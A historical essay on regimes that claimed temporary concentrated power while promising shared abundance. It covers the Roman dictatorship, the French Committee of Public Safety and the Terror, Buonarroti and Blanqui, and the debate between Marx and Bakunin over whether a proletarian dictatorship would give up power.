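# Revolutionary vanguards that promised temporary power and future shared abundance

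## What it means to claim power temporarily for the sake of a shared future

In 1793, the leaders of revolutionary France decreed that their government would remain revolutionary until peace came. Several other political movements have since claimed concentrated power while promising that it would be temporary. The Bolsheviks and the Chinese Communist Party did this, and nationalist parties in Taiwan and newly independent African states made similar claims.

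The claim usually takes a similar form. A small, organised group says that people cannot be free, or cannot have enough, under present conditions. It argues that only concentrated power can change those conditions, because the people who profit from them also control the courts, the army and the land. The group says that once conditions have changed, concentrated power will no longer be needed and will end.

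A group that claims power temporarily may be right that the old order is as bad as it says and that only concentrated power can change it, but wrong that the power will end afterwards. That last claim has to be examined separately, though none of the three is absurd on its face. Governments at war postpone elections and later hold them. Great landowners seldom vote to give up their land, and a majority that wants reform may find that every lawful way to get it must go through an office its opponents hold.

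Much depends on the end condition, meaning whatever is supposed to end the temporary power. It can be a date, an event such as a peace treaty, or a state of affairs such as the disappearance of classes.

### The Roman dictatorship

Temporary supreme power is much older than the modern revolutions. The early Roman Republic had a form of it, the dictatorship, that seems to have worked, and Montesquieu and Rousseau both thought it legitimate. The word "dictatorship" had a good reputation until the French Revolution, when politicians began using it as an accusation, as the legal historian Marc de Wilde (2020) describes in *Roman dictatorship in the French Revolution*.

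Rome normally divided power among elected magistrates, including two consuls chosen each year who could veto each other. In a crisis this could be too slow, so the Senate would advise the consuls to name a dictator. The historian Bret Devereaux (2022), in *Collections*, counts about 85 dictatorships between 501 and 202 BC. A consul could nominate almost anyone except himself. He appointed the dictator for a stated task, usually to lead a military campaign but sometimes only to preside over an election or perform a religious rite. The dictator served for six months or until he had finished the task, whichever came first. The other magistrates stayed in office throughout.

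Other people could also undo a bad appointment. In 249 BC the Senate told the consul Publius Claudius Pulcher to name a dictator. Furious, he named one of his own former slaves, who soon had to resign.

The most famous holder of Rome's temporary dictatorship is Cincinnatus, who rescued a trapped Roman army in 458 BC. According to the Roman historian Livy's *Ab urbe condita*, he resigned on the sixteenth day of a six-month term. Livy adds that Cincinnatus would have left sooner but stayed for the trial of Volscius, where fear of him kept the tribunes, the officials who protected ordinary citizens, from obstructing the proceedings. Admiring versions of the story tend to omit this. Mamercus, another of Livy's dictators, passed a law shortening the censors' term and then, to prove that he disliked long tenure, told the crowd, "I now lay down my dictatorship."

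Historians disagree about how firm the six-month limit on Roman dictatorships was. The Greek historian Appian states it without qualification in *Civil Wars*. But De Wilde reexamined the evidence and found that six of 94 recorded dictators seem to have stayed well past six months, and that no surviving source mentions a quarrel about it, according to Lukas van den Berge's *Roman Dictatorship*. Mark Wilson reaches a similar view in *Dictator*, according to a 2022 notice in the *Bryn Mawr Classical Review*. Wilson thinks the early dictators established a custom of resigning once the job was done, and that this custom replaced whatever fixed term there had been. Among 66 cases, he finds one man who tried to outstay his mandate.

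These dictators probably left office for reasons other than the time limit. Devereaux argues that they had no means of staying. A dictator could not make laws on his own, the other magistrates could refuse to cooperate, and his soldiers were citizens under his command for a few months who, to keep him in power, would have had to help abolish their own voting assemblies. De Wilde's *The Dictator's Trust* (2012) gives more weight to *fides*, the duty of good faith, which Romans considered moral and religious as well as legal. The two accounts are broadly compatible, since a dictator who broke faith would have lost the cooperation he depended on.

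The dictators' record may look cleaner than it was. Van den Berge cites the political theorist Nomi Lazar, who lists seven dictators whose laws significantly changed the structure of government, so the office was less purely protective than its admirers believed. Livy also wrote centuries after the early dictators and wanted to give his readers examples of good and bad character, so his history would tend to include stories of dictators who gave up power gracefully.

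Two generals later removed the time limit. In 82 BC Lucius Cornelius Sulla, whose army had just taken Rome, had an assembly make him dictator until the state stood on what Appian calls "a firm foundation". He resigned about three years later. Julius Caesar took the title on the same pattern from 49 BC and accepted it for life early in 44 BC. Conspirators killed him within weeks.

The early Roman dictatorship is a useful standard for the modern cases, but its purpose was very different. A Roman dictator took office to defeat an enemy or hold an election so that ordinary government could continue, whereas a revolutionary movement wants to replace ordinary government. That includes the magistrates and assemblies who could have told a dictator to step down, so the movement should explain who will do that job instead.

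### Three questions to ask of every case

**Who decides that the end condition has arrived?** In early Rome the dictator himself usually decided, but other people could check whether he had finished his task, for example by seeing whether the enemy had gone. Sulla also decided for himself, but his task was to put the republic on a firm foundation, and nobody could have shown him that it was now firm enough. Appian took the vote that made Sulla dictator to mean that the Romans had a master "for as long a time as he pleased". Wilson reads *perpetuus* in Caesar's title as "uninterrupted" rather than permanent, and thinks Caesar might one day have stepped down. Even on that reading, Caesar would have chosen the day.

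A promise to give up power on a set date leaves the least room for interpretation, though rulers can always try to change the date. If the promise depends on an event such as peace, everyone can see when it happens, but a government that must leave when the war ends has some reason to keep the war going. A promise that depends on a state of affairs, such as the disappearance of classes, leaves the most room for interpretation. Judging whether classes have disappeared requires a theory of what a class is, and the people in power may be the ones who decide which theory is correct.

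Some rulers have more to lose by giving up power than others. An early Roman dictator lost very little. He went back to being a senior Roman, with a better reputation than before, and Devereaux points out that resigning early was good politics. Sulla had far more to fear, including from his victims' relatives. By Appian's count, he had destroyed or banished ninety senators, fifteen former consuls and 2,600 knights, the wealthy order below the senators. He still resigned, dismissed his bodyguard and walked to the forum with a few friends.

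Appian thinks Sulla retired simply because he was tired of power. But Appian also mentions 120,000 veterans across Italy to whom Sulla had given land and money, and 10,000 slaves whom he had freed and made citizens. They were counting on Sulla's safety to protect them from punishment for what they had done for him. With that many armed dependants, Sulla could retire without giving up much protection. The question therefore has to cover the followers as well as the leader, because a leader may be ready to go when thousands of officials and soldiers would lose their houses, incomes or immunity if he did.

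Appian tells of a boy who followed Sulla home one day after he had resigned as dictator, shouting abuse. Sulla put up with it, remarking that this young man would stop the next holder of such power from laying it down. Caesar drew roughly that lesson, if Suetonius is right. *The Life of Julius Caesar* reports at second hand Caesar's jibe that Sulla "did not know his A. B. C." when he resigned.

Whether people can compel their rulers to give up temporary power depends on leverage, meaning whatever they can withhold, such as work, taxes, military service, votes or obedience. The citizens of early Rome had considerable leverage because they were also the army. Sulla's soldiers, however, had served under him for more than half a decade by the time he took the city, as Devereaux notes, and the law that made him dictator also put him beyond the tribunes' reach. Appian says nobody was troubling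 him when he resigned.

Sulla's resignation was real and shows that a ruler whom nobody can compel may still leave, but it gave no protection against the next dictator. Political scientists call a promise a credible commitment when others can rely on it because the person who made it could not break it, or would suffer for doing so. Sulla's promise was not a credible commitment, even though he kept it. When Caesar became dictator for life, there was no lawful way to remove him, and more than sixty men joined the plot to kill him. In *Life of Caesar*, Plutarch calls his rule a tyranny because it made an already unaccountable power permanent.

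### The words that the later movements used

Most of the movements after 1848 took their vocabulary from the German writers Karl Marx and Friedrich Engels, and several of the words have narrower meanings than in ordinary speech.

The means of production are the things people need to produce goods, apart from their own labour, such as land, mines, factories and machines. A class is a group of people who stand in the same relation to those things. Income and manners do not determine class, so a well-paid engineer and a badly paid porter can belong to the same one. In a capitalist society, the bourgeoisie own the means of production and hire others to work them. The proletariat own none and must sell their labour for wages to live.

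Marxists use "the state" to mean the army, the police, the courts and the officials, considered as the instrument with which one class holds down another. They can therefore predict the end of the state and still expect public services such as the railways to be administered. If the state exists only because classes do, it has no function once classes are gone. The dictatorship of the proletariat, the rule of the working class over its former rulers, is meant to last from the overthrow of capitalism until that point. The phrase refers to rule by a whole class, and Marxists have quarrelled bitterly over whether a party, or one man, can exercise that rule on the class's behalf.

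Followers of the Bolshevik leader Vladimir Lenin divide what comes after capitalism into two phases. In socialism, the lower phase, the public owns the means of production and people receive pay according to their work. In communism, the higher phase, there are no classes and no state, and people receive goods according to their needs. A country ruled by a communist party is therefore not a communist society in this sense, and the parties generally did not say that it was.

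A vanguard party is a disciplined group of committed revolutionaries who claim they should lead a class or a people because they understand its interests better than it yet does. They base their authority on knowledge, which an election cannot confer or take away, and they can treat disagreement from the people they lead as a sign that the people are not ready. That makes it harder to say who outside the party could declare its work done.

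### Giving up power, sharing wealth and ending coercion

Communism as Lenin's followers define it bundles together three promises which admirers and opponents alike often treat as one.

One promise is that the rulers will give up power and that people they have not picked will be able to replace them. The early Roman dictatorship offered only this. The consuls, like the dictator, had attendants who carried rods and axes in front of them as signs of the power to punish, and a rich man before the emergency was still rich after it. Sulla also kept this promise eventually, but he first confiscated his enemies' property and settled his soldiers on land taken from Italian towns, which did not share wealth with everyone.

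Another is a promise to share wealth, which can mean either that everyone receives enough food, housing and schooling or that everyone has some say over the farms and factories that provide them. A government could fully provide these goods without giving people any say over how they are produced. People would then be better off, perhaps much better off, but would have no way to insist on the same provision the next year if the government changed its mind.

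The most ambitious of the three promises is to abolish coercion. A party that loses an election and hands over its ministries has given up power, but the police keep working under a new minister. To abolish coercion, a movement would have to create a society that needs no police or prisons because nobody has to be forced.

These promises can also conflict. Sharing wealth on a large scale requires officials to take it from those who have it and distribute it, usually with some force. Marxists reply that force is needed only during the transition, because people will have little left to fight over once there is plenty and no class lives off another. A sceptic can accept that there will be plenty and still doubt this, since well-fed people also quarrel about status, religion and who gives the orders. The three promises should come true together if the Marxists are right about where coercion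 comes from, but if they are wrong, a party can keep saying for a very long time that it cannot leave yet because the sharing is not finished.

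## The French revolutionary government, 1793 to 1795

France became a republic in September 1792, when a newly elected assembly, the National Convention, abolished the monarchy. Almost any man of 21 or over who lived by his own labour could vote for its members, according to New World Encyclopedia's *National Convention*. The Convention's main job was to write a constitution, which it finished on 24 June 1793. By then Austria, Prussia, Britain and Spain were at war with France, a Catholic and royalist revolt had spread through the Vendée in the west, and Lyon and Marseille had rejected the Convention's authority. Early that June, armed Parisians had forced the deputies to expel the leading Girondins, the more moderate republicans. The expulsion left control to the Jacobins, radicals named after the Paris club where they met.

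The new constitution was very democratic for its time. It guaranteed public relief, public education and unlimited freedom of the press, and had citizens elect their justices of the peace every year (translated in Anderson, *The Constitutions and Other Select Documents Illustrative of the History of France*, 1904). About 1.8 million men voted to accept it that summer and fewer than 20,000 voted against, though most eligible voters stayed away. Hippolyte Taine, a nineteenth-century historian who detested the Jacobins, drew attention to the absentees and to pressure on the voters in work republished by Liberty Fund. The Convention nationale's *Procès-verbal des monumens, de la Marche et des Discours de la Fête* describes the festival held in Paris on 10 August to inaugurate the constitution. Envoys from the local voters' meetings attended, and the deputies then put the text away in a cedar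 chest.

The constitution of 1793 never took effect. When a deputy proposed preparing for elections, Maximilien Robespierre, the best-known Jacobin, warned that they would replace the Convention with agents of the enemy. On 10 October his ally Louis-Antoine de Saint-Just asked the deputies to make the emergency official. They decreed that the provisional government was "revolutionary until the peace", in the words of Alpha History's *The National Convention creates emergency government (1793)*. The decree did not specify with whom France had to be at peace. Under a law passed in September, local committees could already arrest political suspects for their remarks or connections and hold them until the peace.

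### How the committees acquired their power

The Committee of Public Safety, which led this government, began with far fewer powers than it later held. The Convention created it in April 1793 for a term of one month. It could meet in secret and direct the ministers, but it had to submit a written report every week and could not arrest ordinary citizens. The Convention renewed its term every month for more than a year, adding powers along the way. A second body, the Committee of General Security, ran the police.

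The law of 14 Frimaire (4 December 1793) turned these improvised powers into a system. Anderson calls it the constitution of the Reign of Terror. It put ministers, generals and local authorities under the supervision of the Committee of Public Safety. The elected authorities of the departments, some of which had joined the summer's revolts, lost all authority over revolutionary laws. In each district a "national agent" had to write to the two committees every ten days, naming officials who were slow or disloyal. The law also curbed some local abuses by disbanding unauthorised revolutionary armies and forbidding officials to levy taxes without a decree. The committees still had to report to the Convention every month.

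Some deputies were uneasy about how much power the bill concentrated. *Suite de la discussion sur l'organisation du gouvernement révolutionnaire* records the debate on the day it passed. Jacques-Nicolas Billaud-Varenne, speaking for the Committee, answered the complaint that France kept getting provisional governments and never a definitive one. He said that the constitution could not yet be applied and that a large assembly that debated in public could not become despotic. Joseph Fayau said that the prospect of the Committee appointing the national agents frightened him. Merlin de Thionville wanted voters to choose replacements for any officials the government dismissed, arguing that the people had shown they could get rid of intriguers.

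Georges Couthon, a member of the Committee, granted that it was a crime to infringe the people's right to elect, unless extraordinary circumstances required it for their own happiness. He thought the circumstances did require it, because intriguers would capture the electoral assemblies and the people might choose men who would betray them. The Convention accepted his proposal that it fill the posts itself and call the appointments provisional. Couthon accepted that the people were sovereign but denied that they could safely use their sovereignty just then. Later revolutionaries would often argue the same way.

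The Committee's members insisted that they were subordinate to the Convention. On 29 November, Merlin suggested renaming the Committee the "committee of government". Bertrand Barère objected that it was only the Convention's arm, and that liberty would be lost on the day government left the Convention, according to the newspaper reports in *Articles adoptés du projet de décret, présenté par Billaud-Varenne*, by Thuriot, Billaud-Varenne and colleagues.

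### Robespierre's theory of revolutionary government

On 25 December, in *Rapport de Robespierre au nom du comité de salut public*, Robespierre gave the Convention a general argument for what it was doing. He said that revolutionary government founds a republic and constitutional government preserves it, so the two need different rules. Once liberty has won and is at peace, he argued, the main danger to citizens is the abuse of public power, so the rules should restrain the government. During a revolution, factions attack the public power itself, and it has to be able to defend itself. He said that demanding the constitution's protections at that point meant treating war like peace and sickness like health. He compared the constitution to a ship that was meant to sail but would be foolish to launch in a storm.

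Robespierre thought the revolutionary government's power should have limits. He wanted it to follow ordinary principles wherever it safely could, and to leave private interests alone when interfering brought no public benefit. But he named nobody outside the government who could enforce these limits. He said that the faster and freer its power, the more it had to be guided by good faith, and that liberty would be lost if that power ever fell into impure hands. He added that the French people trusted the character of the Convention more than the institution itself.

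In a declaration of rights he had proposed eight months earlier, also translated by Anderson, he called any institution vicious unless it assumed that "the people are good and the magistrate is corruptible". Emergency powers hardly make a magistrate less corruptible, though he could have replied that he wrote those words for peacetime.

Robespierre also described the war in a way that made its end hard to recognise. He claimed that foreign courts had set up a secret government inside France, with its own committees, treasury and agents, and that these agents would go on directing the counter-revolution "eternally". France did have spies and traitors, but a treaty could end the war with Austria without proving that no hidden enemies remained.

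Robespierre expanded the government's task further on 5 February 1794. In *On Political Morality*, he told the deputies to combine the spirit of revolutionary government with the general principles of democracy. He said democracy depended on virtue, meaning love of the nation and its laws, and that during a revolution virtue also needed terror, meaning swift and inflexible justice. His goal was still the peaceful rule of constitutional laws, but he now held that "what tends to corrupt is counter-revolutionary", as the Modern History Sourcebook translates it. The government would have to judge for itself when the people had become virtuous.

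### The promise to share the suspects' property

Until early 1794, the government had mainly promised that constitutional rule would return. To keep necessities affordable, the Convention had also capped most of their prices in September 1793 at a third above 1790 levels. It had capped wages at half above 1790 levels. The Ventôse decrees of early 1794, named after a month in the new calendar, went further by promising poor supporters of the Revolution a share of its enemies' property.

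The Ventôse decrees of 1794 arose from an attempt to release prisoners. According to the editor's note in Saint-Just (2017), prisoners' complaints had led the Convention to ask the two committees how to stop wrongful arrests. Saint-Just reported back on 26 February. He told the deputies that they were not acting as judges, because the prisoners were held for the safety of the people and the government, not as a result of judicial proceedings. The Convention agreed to confiscate the property of detainees found to be enemies of the Revolution, hold them until the peace, and then banish them. A few days later it ordered every commune to list its poor patriots, so that the committee could propose how to compensate them from this property.

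The government carried out very little of this. It planned six commissions to sort the guilty detainees from the innocent but set up only two, and many communes were slow with their lists. No general distribution of property had begun when Robespierre fell in July. The historian Albert Mathiez saw the decrees as the start of a new social revolution. Georges Lefebvre, who studied their effects on the countryside, thought they were largely a political manoeuvre to win over the poor. The slow execution fits Lefebvre's view a little better, though five months is not long to redistribute property across a country at war.

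### Whether the Terror outlived the danger

The government's military record was impressive. Its forces retook Lyon in October 1793 and the port of Toulon in December, and destroyed the main Vendéan army days later. On 26 June 1794 they defeated the Austrians and their allies at Fleurus, which opened the way into Belgium and removed the immediate threat of invasion.

Sixteen days before Fleurus, the Convention had passed the law of 22 Prairial, which made it much easier for the Revolutionary Tribunal in Paris to convict. The law defined enemies of the people to include anyone who spread false news, misled opinion or depraved morals. Death became the only penalty, and accused conspirators lost the right to counsel. The court could do without witnesses if it had other evidence, including "moral" evidence.

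The standard count of the victims comes from Donald Greer's *The Incidence of the Terror during the French Revolution* (1935). Greer found 16,594 death sentences across France. The executions he could date peaked at 3,517 in January 1794, fell to 589 in March, rose to 1,157 in June and 1,397 in July, and dropped to 86 in August. In Paris, the tribunal sent more people to the guillotine in the seven weeks after the law of 22 Prairial than in the previous fourteen months. These figures understate the killing because they leave out people who died in prison and the many people soldiers killed without trial in the Vendée.

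Historians sympathetic to the Jacobins, including Mathiez, have argued that the Terror was a response to invasion and civil war. Greer's regional figures support this view. About 70 per cent of the death sentences came from the two main regions of revolt, the west and the southeast, and some departments had none. Part of the rise in Paris was also administrative, because the government had closed most of the provincial revolutionary courts that spring and sent their cases to the capital.

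François Furet, in *Penser la Révolution française* (1978), argued that the Terror came from the revolutionaries' own ideas, above all their belief in endless conspiracies. His best evidence is the timing of the executions. Most of those in December 1793 and January 1794 followed victories over the rebels, and those in June and July 1794 came when the republic was safer than it had been for a year. War and revolt explain fairly well why the Convention created emergency courts and where most of the victims died, but they explain much less well why a court needed less evidence in June 1794 than it had the previous autumn.

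"Until the peace" was also a poor end condition in practice. France made peace with Prussia in April 1795, but with Austria only in October 1797 and with Britain in March 1802. If the deputies had followed their decree strictly, revolutionary government would have lasted more than eight years. By the time Britain signed, Napoleon Bonaparte had ruled France for over two years, and he became consul for life a few months later.

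### How the deputies ended it

The government fell because the Convention stopped supporting it. The Committee of Public Safety directed the armies and much of the administration, but it needed the Convention's deputies to renew its powers every month. Like the early Roman dictators, it depended on people it had not replaced. For most of a year the deputies went along with it, even when it sent some of them to the guillotine, including the popular Georges Danton in April 1794.

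The law of 22 Prairial made many deputies fear for their lives. It let the committees send people to the tribunal and overrode earlier laws that conflicted with it, so deputies suspected they had lost their main protection, the rule that only the Convention could put a deputy on trial. On 26 July, Robespierre told the Convention that there were conspirators among its members and within the committees, but he refused to name them. Anyone who had quarrelled with him could assume they were among the accused.

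The next day, 9 Thermidor, deputies interrupted Saint-Just soon after he began to speak and shouted Robespierre down. In the speech he was trying to give, Saint-Just argued that factions would disappear only when institutions limited authority, a sensible idea that he proposed very late. The Convention voted to arrest both men, along with Couthon and two other deputies. The Paris city government freed them and called out the city's armed citizens, but too few came, and those who did drifted away during the night. The Convention's forces recaptured the prisoners and executed Robespierre, Saint-Just and Couthon without trial on 28 July.

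Several of the deputies who brought Robespierre down had organised mass executions themselves, and they cared more about survival than the constitution. The Convention quickly repealed the law of 22 Prairial and required a quarter of the Committee's members to leave each month, but it did not call elections. In November 1794 the deputies were still discussing the laws needed to put the constitution into effect (Barrère de Vieuzac, Pelet and colleagues, *Discours de Barère sur la préparation des lois organiques de la Constitution*). The following May, hungry Parisians broke into the Convention demanding bread and the constitution of 1793, and troops put down the rising.

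In August 1795 the Convention adopted a different constitution. It generally limited the vote to taxpayers, who chose electors from among people who met a property qualification. The electors then chose the legislators. The outgoing deputies, who had ended the emergency government, also reserved two-thirds of the seats in the new legislature for themselves.

### From an emergency to a plan

The journalist François-Noël Babeuf, who called himself Gracchus after the Roman land reformers, thought the Revolution was unfinished. He wanted everyone to put what they produced into common stores and receive an equal share. In 1796 he and a small group of conspirators planned to overthrow the new government and restore the constitution of 1793. An informer betrayed them before they could act, and Babeuf was guillotined in 1797.

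One of the conspirators, the Italian-born Filippo Buonarroti, survived prison and published a history of the plot in 1828. By his account, the conspirators planned to delay free elections after their victory. They considered a single dictator but settled on an assembly with one democrat from each department. They would nominate the members, and the insurgent people of Paris would approve them. Buonarroti argued that people who had grown up under inequality and despotism were badly prepared to choose the leaders of a revolution, and would need some time under wise revolutionary authority before they could use the constitution.

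Buonarroti gave a new reason for postponing elections. Robespierre had defended revolutionary government as a response to a war already under way. Buonarroti's argument applied even without a war, because the people would still have the habits of the old society after a quick and bloodless victory. He made dictatorship a planned stage of every revolution, intended to educate the people, rather than an emergency measure.

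Buonarroti's book became a manual for the secret societies of the 1830s. Their most famous organiser was Louis-Auguste Blanqui, who spent about half his adult life in prison for plotting against successive French governments. One of his societies taught recruits that the people would need a revolutionary power for some time after the rising, because the old society had left them too sick to govern themselves.

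In 1848 a revolution gave nearly all Frenchmen the vote, and Blanqui demanded that the new government postpone the elections. He argued that peasants had heard only from priests and landlords for decades and would vote as they were told until republicans had time to reach them. The government delayed the vote by two weeks, and the country elected a largely conservative assembly, as Blanqui had predicted. He later wrote that a year of dictatorship by Paris would have spared France the decades that followed. Lenin, who admired the Jacobins, later faced the same problem when Russia's voters did not choose his party. Neither Buonarroti nor Blanqui explained how anyone other than the revolutionaries educating the people could decide when the people had learned enough.

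## Marx, Engels and the anarchist prediction, 1848 to 1878

Marx and Engels agreed with Buonarroti and Blanqui that whoever overthrew the old order would have to rule by force for a time, but disagreed with them about who that should be. The rules of the International Working Men's Association, a federation of unions and socialist groups that Marx helped lead from 1864, stated that workers had to emancipate themselves. Marx also did not want a government that schooled its people for freedom. When German socialists proposed in 1875 that the state should provide elementary education, Marx answered in *Critique of the Gotha Programme* that the German state needed a stern education from the people.

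Marx and Engels expected the workers' rule to last until there were no more classes, whereas the Jacobins had waited for peace and Buonarroti for a better-educated people. They thought economic change would end class divisions, so nobody would have to certify that the people had become virtuous or wise.

### Why the state was supposed to disappear

Radicals had wanted to abolish the state long before Marx. The American socialist Hal Draper (1970) shows in *The Death of the State in Marx and Engels* that the idea was commonplace by the 1840s, and that the two men picked it up in their twenties. Within a few years they had moved it from the beginning of the revolution to the end. They argued that if people abolished the state while the conditions that made it necessary still existed, they would have to rebuild it under another name. In 1850 Marx mocked the French newspaper owner Émile de Girardin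 for rebuilding the state in this way. Girardin wanted to replace it with a kind of insurance office that could penalise people who undervalued their wealth and outlaw anyone who refused to join.

In the *Communist Manifesto* of 1848, Marx and Engels defined political power as "merely the organized power of one class for oppressing another". By their argument, workers who win power still need police and soldiers at first, to take over the land and factories and stop the old owners from getting them back. But once society owns the means of production, nobody can live by owning what others must use. Everyone is then a worker, so the working class has nobody left to rule and its supremacy ends.

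Thirty years later, Engels explained in *Anti-Dühring* why he thought this would happen. In a modern factory hundreds of people make each product together, but the owner still takes it as if he had made it himself. Each owner plans carefully inside his factory but competes blindly with other owners, which forces him to produce more and to replace workers with machines, until there are more goods than people can afford to buy. Engels counted five general crises since 1825 and thought Europe was in the sixth. Meanwhile, he argued, capitalism was turning most people into wage workers, who would eventually take over the means of production through the state.

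Engels called this takeover the state's last independent act as a state. Afterwards the state would have less and less to do, and the administration of things would replace the government of persons. It would die out, or "wither away" in the more familiar English translation, without anyone having to abolish it. The formula about persons and things came from the French thinker Henri de Saint-Simon. Draper remarks that Saint-Simon's plans were so despotic that they amounted to administering people as if they were things.

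Marxists defined the state as an instrument of class rule, so an official who still sent people to prison after classes had gone would count only as an administrator. Engels seems to have meant more than a change of name, since he expected coercion itself to become unnecessary in one area of life after another, and people could check whether that had happened. His sequence is awkward because the state is supposed to start dying out just after it has taken charge of the whole economy.

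### Why communism needed abundance

Marx's critique of the Gotha Programme, a private commentary on the draft programme of a new German workers' party, appeared in print only in 1890–91. The draft promised workers the full proceeds of their labour. Marx pointed out that no society could deliver this, because it would first have to replace worn-out equipment, expand production and insure against disasters. It would then have to pay for administration, schools, health services and people who could not work. He expected administrative costs to fall as the new society developed, and spending on schools and health to rise.

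In the first phase of communist society, workers would share what was left according to how much they had worked. Each would receive a certificate for the hours supplied, less the deductions, and exchange it for goods that had taken the same amount of labour to make. Nobody could live off property, but people would still be unequal, because some workers are stronger or can work longer hours. If two bakers work the same hours and one of them has three children to support while the other has none, the same certificate leaves the larger family poorer. Marx thought such defects were inevitable in a society that had only just emerged from capitalism.

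Society could adopt the rule "From each according to his ability, to each according to his needs!" only in a higher phase, once people were no longer tied to one narrow occupation, the division between mental and manual work had gone, and people wanted to work for its own sake. Production would also need to have grown until wealth flowed "more abundantly".

Abundance matters here because people can take goods as they need them only if there is enough for everyone. If there are too few flats, somebody has to decide whose need comes first and make the others accept the decision. Marx did not say how much would be enough, and people's idea of what they need may grow as they become richer. The first phase also requires officials to measure everyone's work and guard the common stores, although Marx said little about who they would be.

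Marx wrote that between capitalism and communism there would be a period in which the state could only be "the revolutionary dictatorship of the proletariat". Taken literally, this places the dictatorship before even the first phase of communist society, so class rule could end before abundance arrived. Marx made this less clear by referring soon afterwards to the "future state of communist society", and Lenin later argued that a state would persist throughout the first phase.

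### What Marx meant by dictatorship

Marx wrote to his friend Joseph Weydemeyer in March 1852 that others had discovered classes and the struggle between them. He claimed to have proved that classes belong to particular stages in the development of production, that class struggle necessarily leads to the dictatorship of the proletariat, and that this dictatorship is only a transition to a classless society.

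Draper (1962) argues in *Marx and the Dictatorship of the Proletariat* that Marx did not use the phrase "dictatorship of the proletariat" in the sense it suggests to a modern reader, of one man or one party ruling without elections. Well into the nineteenth century, people still associated "dictatorship" mainly with the Roman office, and writers also applied the word to elected assemblies. In 1848 Marx demanded an "energetic dictatorship" from Germany's elected National Assembly, meaning that it should arm supporters and break the power of the old governments instead of debating constitutional principles.

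Draper finds eleven places where Marx or Engels wrote of the dictatorship of the proletariat, all dating from 1850–52, 1872–75 or 1890–91. In the first two periods Marx was often dealing with Blanqui's followers, and Draper thinks he chose the phrase to correct them. Engels wrote in 1874 that a revolution made by a small minority, as Blanqui's followers wanted, must lead to the dictatorship of that minority, whereas he and Marx wanted the whole class to rule.

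Draper openly wanted to rescue a democratic Marx from both Soviet and anti-communist writers, but his evidence on this point is strong. It does not quite settle what the phrase allowed. Marx described General Cavaignac, who crushed the Paris workers' rising of June 1848, as exercising the dictatorship of the bourgeoisie "by the sabre". So in Marx's usage, a class could dictate through a general. Draper notes that an elected assembly sat alongside Cavaignac, but the example still shows that Marx could call a government the dictatorship of a class without implying that members of that class could control it.

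### The safeguards of the Paris Commune

In March 1871, after France's defeat by Prussia, Parisians rose against the national government and elected their own council, the Commune. The French army destroyed it about two months later. In *The Civil War in France*, Marx praised the Commune as the political form in which workers could at last free themselves. Engels later called it the dictatorship of the proletariat.

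Voters in each district elected the Commune's members and could recall them at short notice. Police and other officials were also subject to recall, and judges were to be elected and subject to recall too. Everyone in public service, from members of the Commune down, was to earn a workman's wage. The Commune's first decree replaced the standing army with the armed people. The Commune also sketched a plan for the rest of France but had no time to develop it. Under the plan, local assemblies would send delegates to Paris with binding instructions and could recall them at any time.

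Marx compared the voters to an employer, who generally knows how to put the right person in a job and quickly corrects a mistake. Citizens had considerable leverage over officials. They made up the army, as in early Rome, and an official who earned a workman's wage had less to lose by leaving than one with a large salary. But the Commune both made the laws and carried them out, and its judges, like its other officials, were to answer to voters, so an outvoted minority would have had few places to appeal. The Commune was also too short-lived, and too busy fighting, to show whether officials would still accept recall after ten years in office.

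### Bakunin's predictions and Marx's replies

Mikhail Bakunin, a Russian nobleman who had spent eight years in prison for his part in the risings of 1848–49, became the best-known anarchist in the International. Its congress at The Hague expelled him in 1872 after a long fight with Marx and his allies. The next year, Bakunin argued in *Statism and Anarchy* that Marx's workers' state would produce new masters. Marx copied long passages from the Russian into a notebook in 1874 and early 1875 and added comments, many of them rude. Bakunin died in 1876 without seeing these notes, which were published in 1926 as *Conspectus of Bakunin's Statism and Anarchy*.

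Bakunin asked whom the proletariat would rule if it became the ruling class. Marx answered that the capitalists would still exist after losing power, and workers would need force until they had changed the economic conditions that produced classes. Bakunin then asked whether all forty million Germans would be members of the government. "Certainly!" Marx wrote, because the system would start with self-government in each commune. Marx also asked in reply whether every member of a trade union sits on its executive committee. That comparison implies that a few people would govern on behalf of the rest, which is hard to reconcile with his answer that everybody would govern.

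Bakunin first predicted that workers who took office would cease to be workers, look down on ordinary people from the heights of the state and represent only themselves. Marx replied that a factory owner does not cease to be a capitalist when he becomes a town councillor. The comparison is weak because the councillor still owns his factory, while a lathe operator who becomes a minister leaves the lathe and lives on government pay. Marx's better example was the manager of a workers' cooperative factory, who gives orders without becoming his colleagues' master. But the members can dismiss him or find work elsewhere, and he has no police. If one organisation owned every factory and commanded the police, a worker who quarrelled with its managers would have far fewer options.

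He also predicted rule by the educated. Because Marxists talked constantly about scientific socialism, he expected a small aristocracy of real and supposed experts to govern people they considered ignorant. The leaders would run a central state bank controlling commerce, industry, farming and even science. State engineers would command the population in two armies, one agricultural and one industrial, and would become a "new privileged political-scientific class".

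Marx objected that "scientific socialism" only meant studying the movement that people were already making, rather than inventing utopias for them. That answers the accusation about the phrase, but it does not explain what would stop experts from ruling. His main reply was about elections, which Bakunin thought would hide the rule of a minority because voters would not know whom or what they were choosing. Marx said the character of an election depends on the economic situation of the voters. Once classes have gone, he argued, no governmental functions remain, and sharing out the other jobs becomes "a business matter, that gives no one domination". On this view, choosing the head of the water board would be like choosing a competent plumber. But people without class differences could still disagree about whether to build a railway or a hospital, and whoever decided would have power over the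 losers.

Bakunin also predicted that urban factory workers would rule over the peasants, whom he thought Marxists despised as backward. Marx's answer to this was his most practical. Peasants formed a large part of the population in continental Europe, he wrote, and could wreck a workers' revolution, as they had in France. A workers' government therefore had to improve their lives immediately. It should make it easier for them to move to collective ownership of their own accord, and it must not begin by abolishing their property or their right to inherit. He added that a social revolution was possible only where capitalism had already made industrial workers an important part of the population. His advice about peasants was sensible, but it relied on the government's good judgement, and he described no power that peasants would have if the government ignored it.

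Finally, Bakunin predicted that the Marxists' dictatorship would not give up power. He said they consoled themselves with the thought that it would be temporary and would educate the people until they no longer needed it. He answered that every dictatorship aims only to perpetuate itself and can teach people nothing but slavery. Marx wrote that the workers' rule could last only until the economic basis of classes had been destroyed, and that the means workers used in the struggle would then fall away.

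### Whether office can create a class

Marx's replies depend on the assumption that classes come from property. On that assumption, officials who own no factories cannot be a ruling class, and any privileges they have are left over from the old society. Bakunin thought that holding office could create a class by itself. His example was Serbia in his own time, where he saw a large body of officials living comfortably at the people's expense. He had also argued in 1869 that unequal education alone would be enough to divide people into rulers and slaves again.

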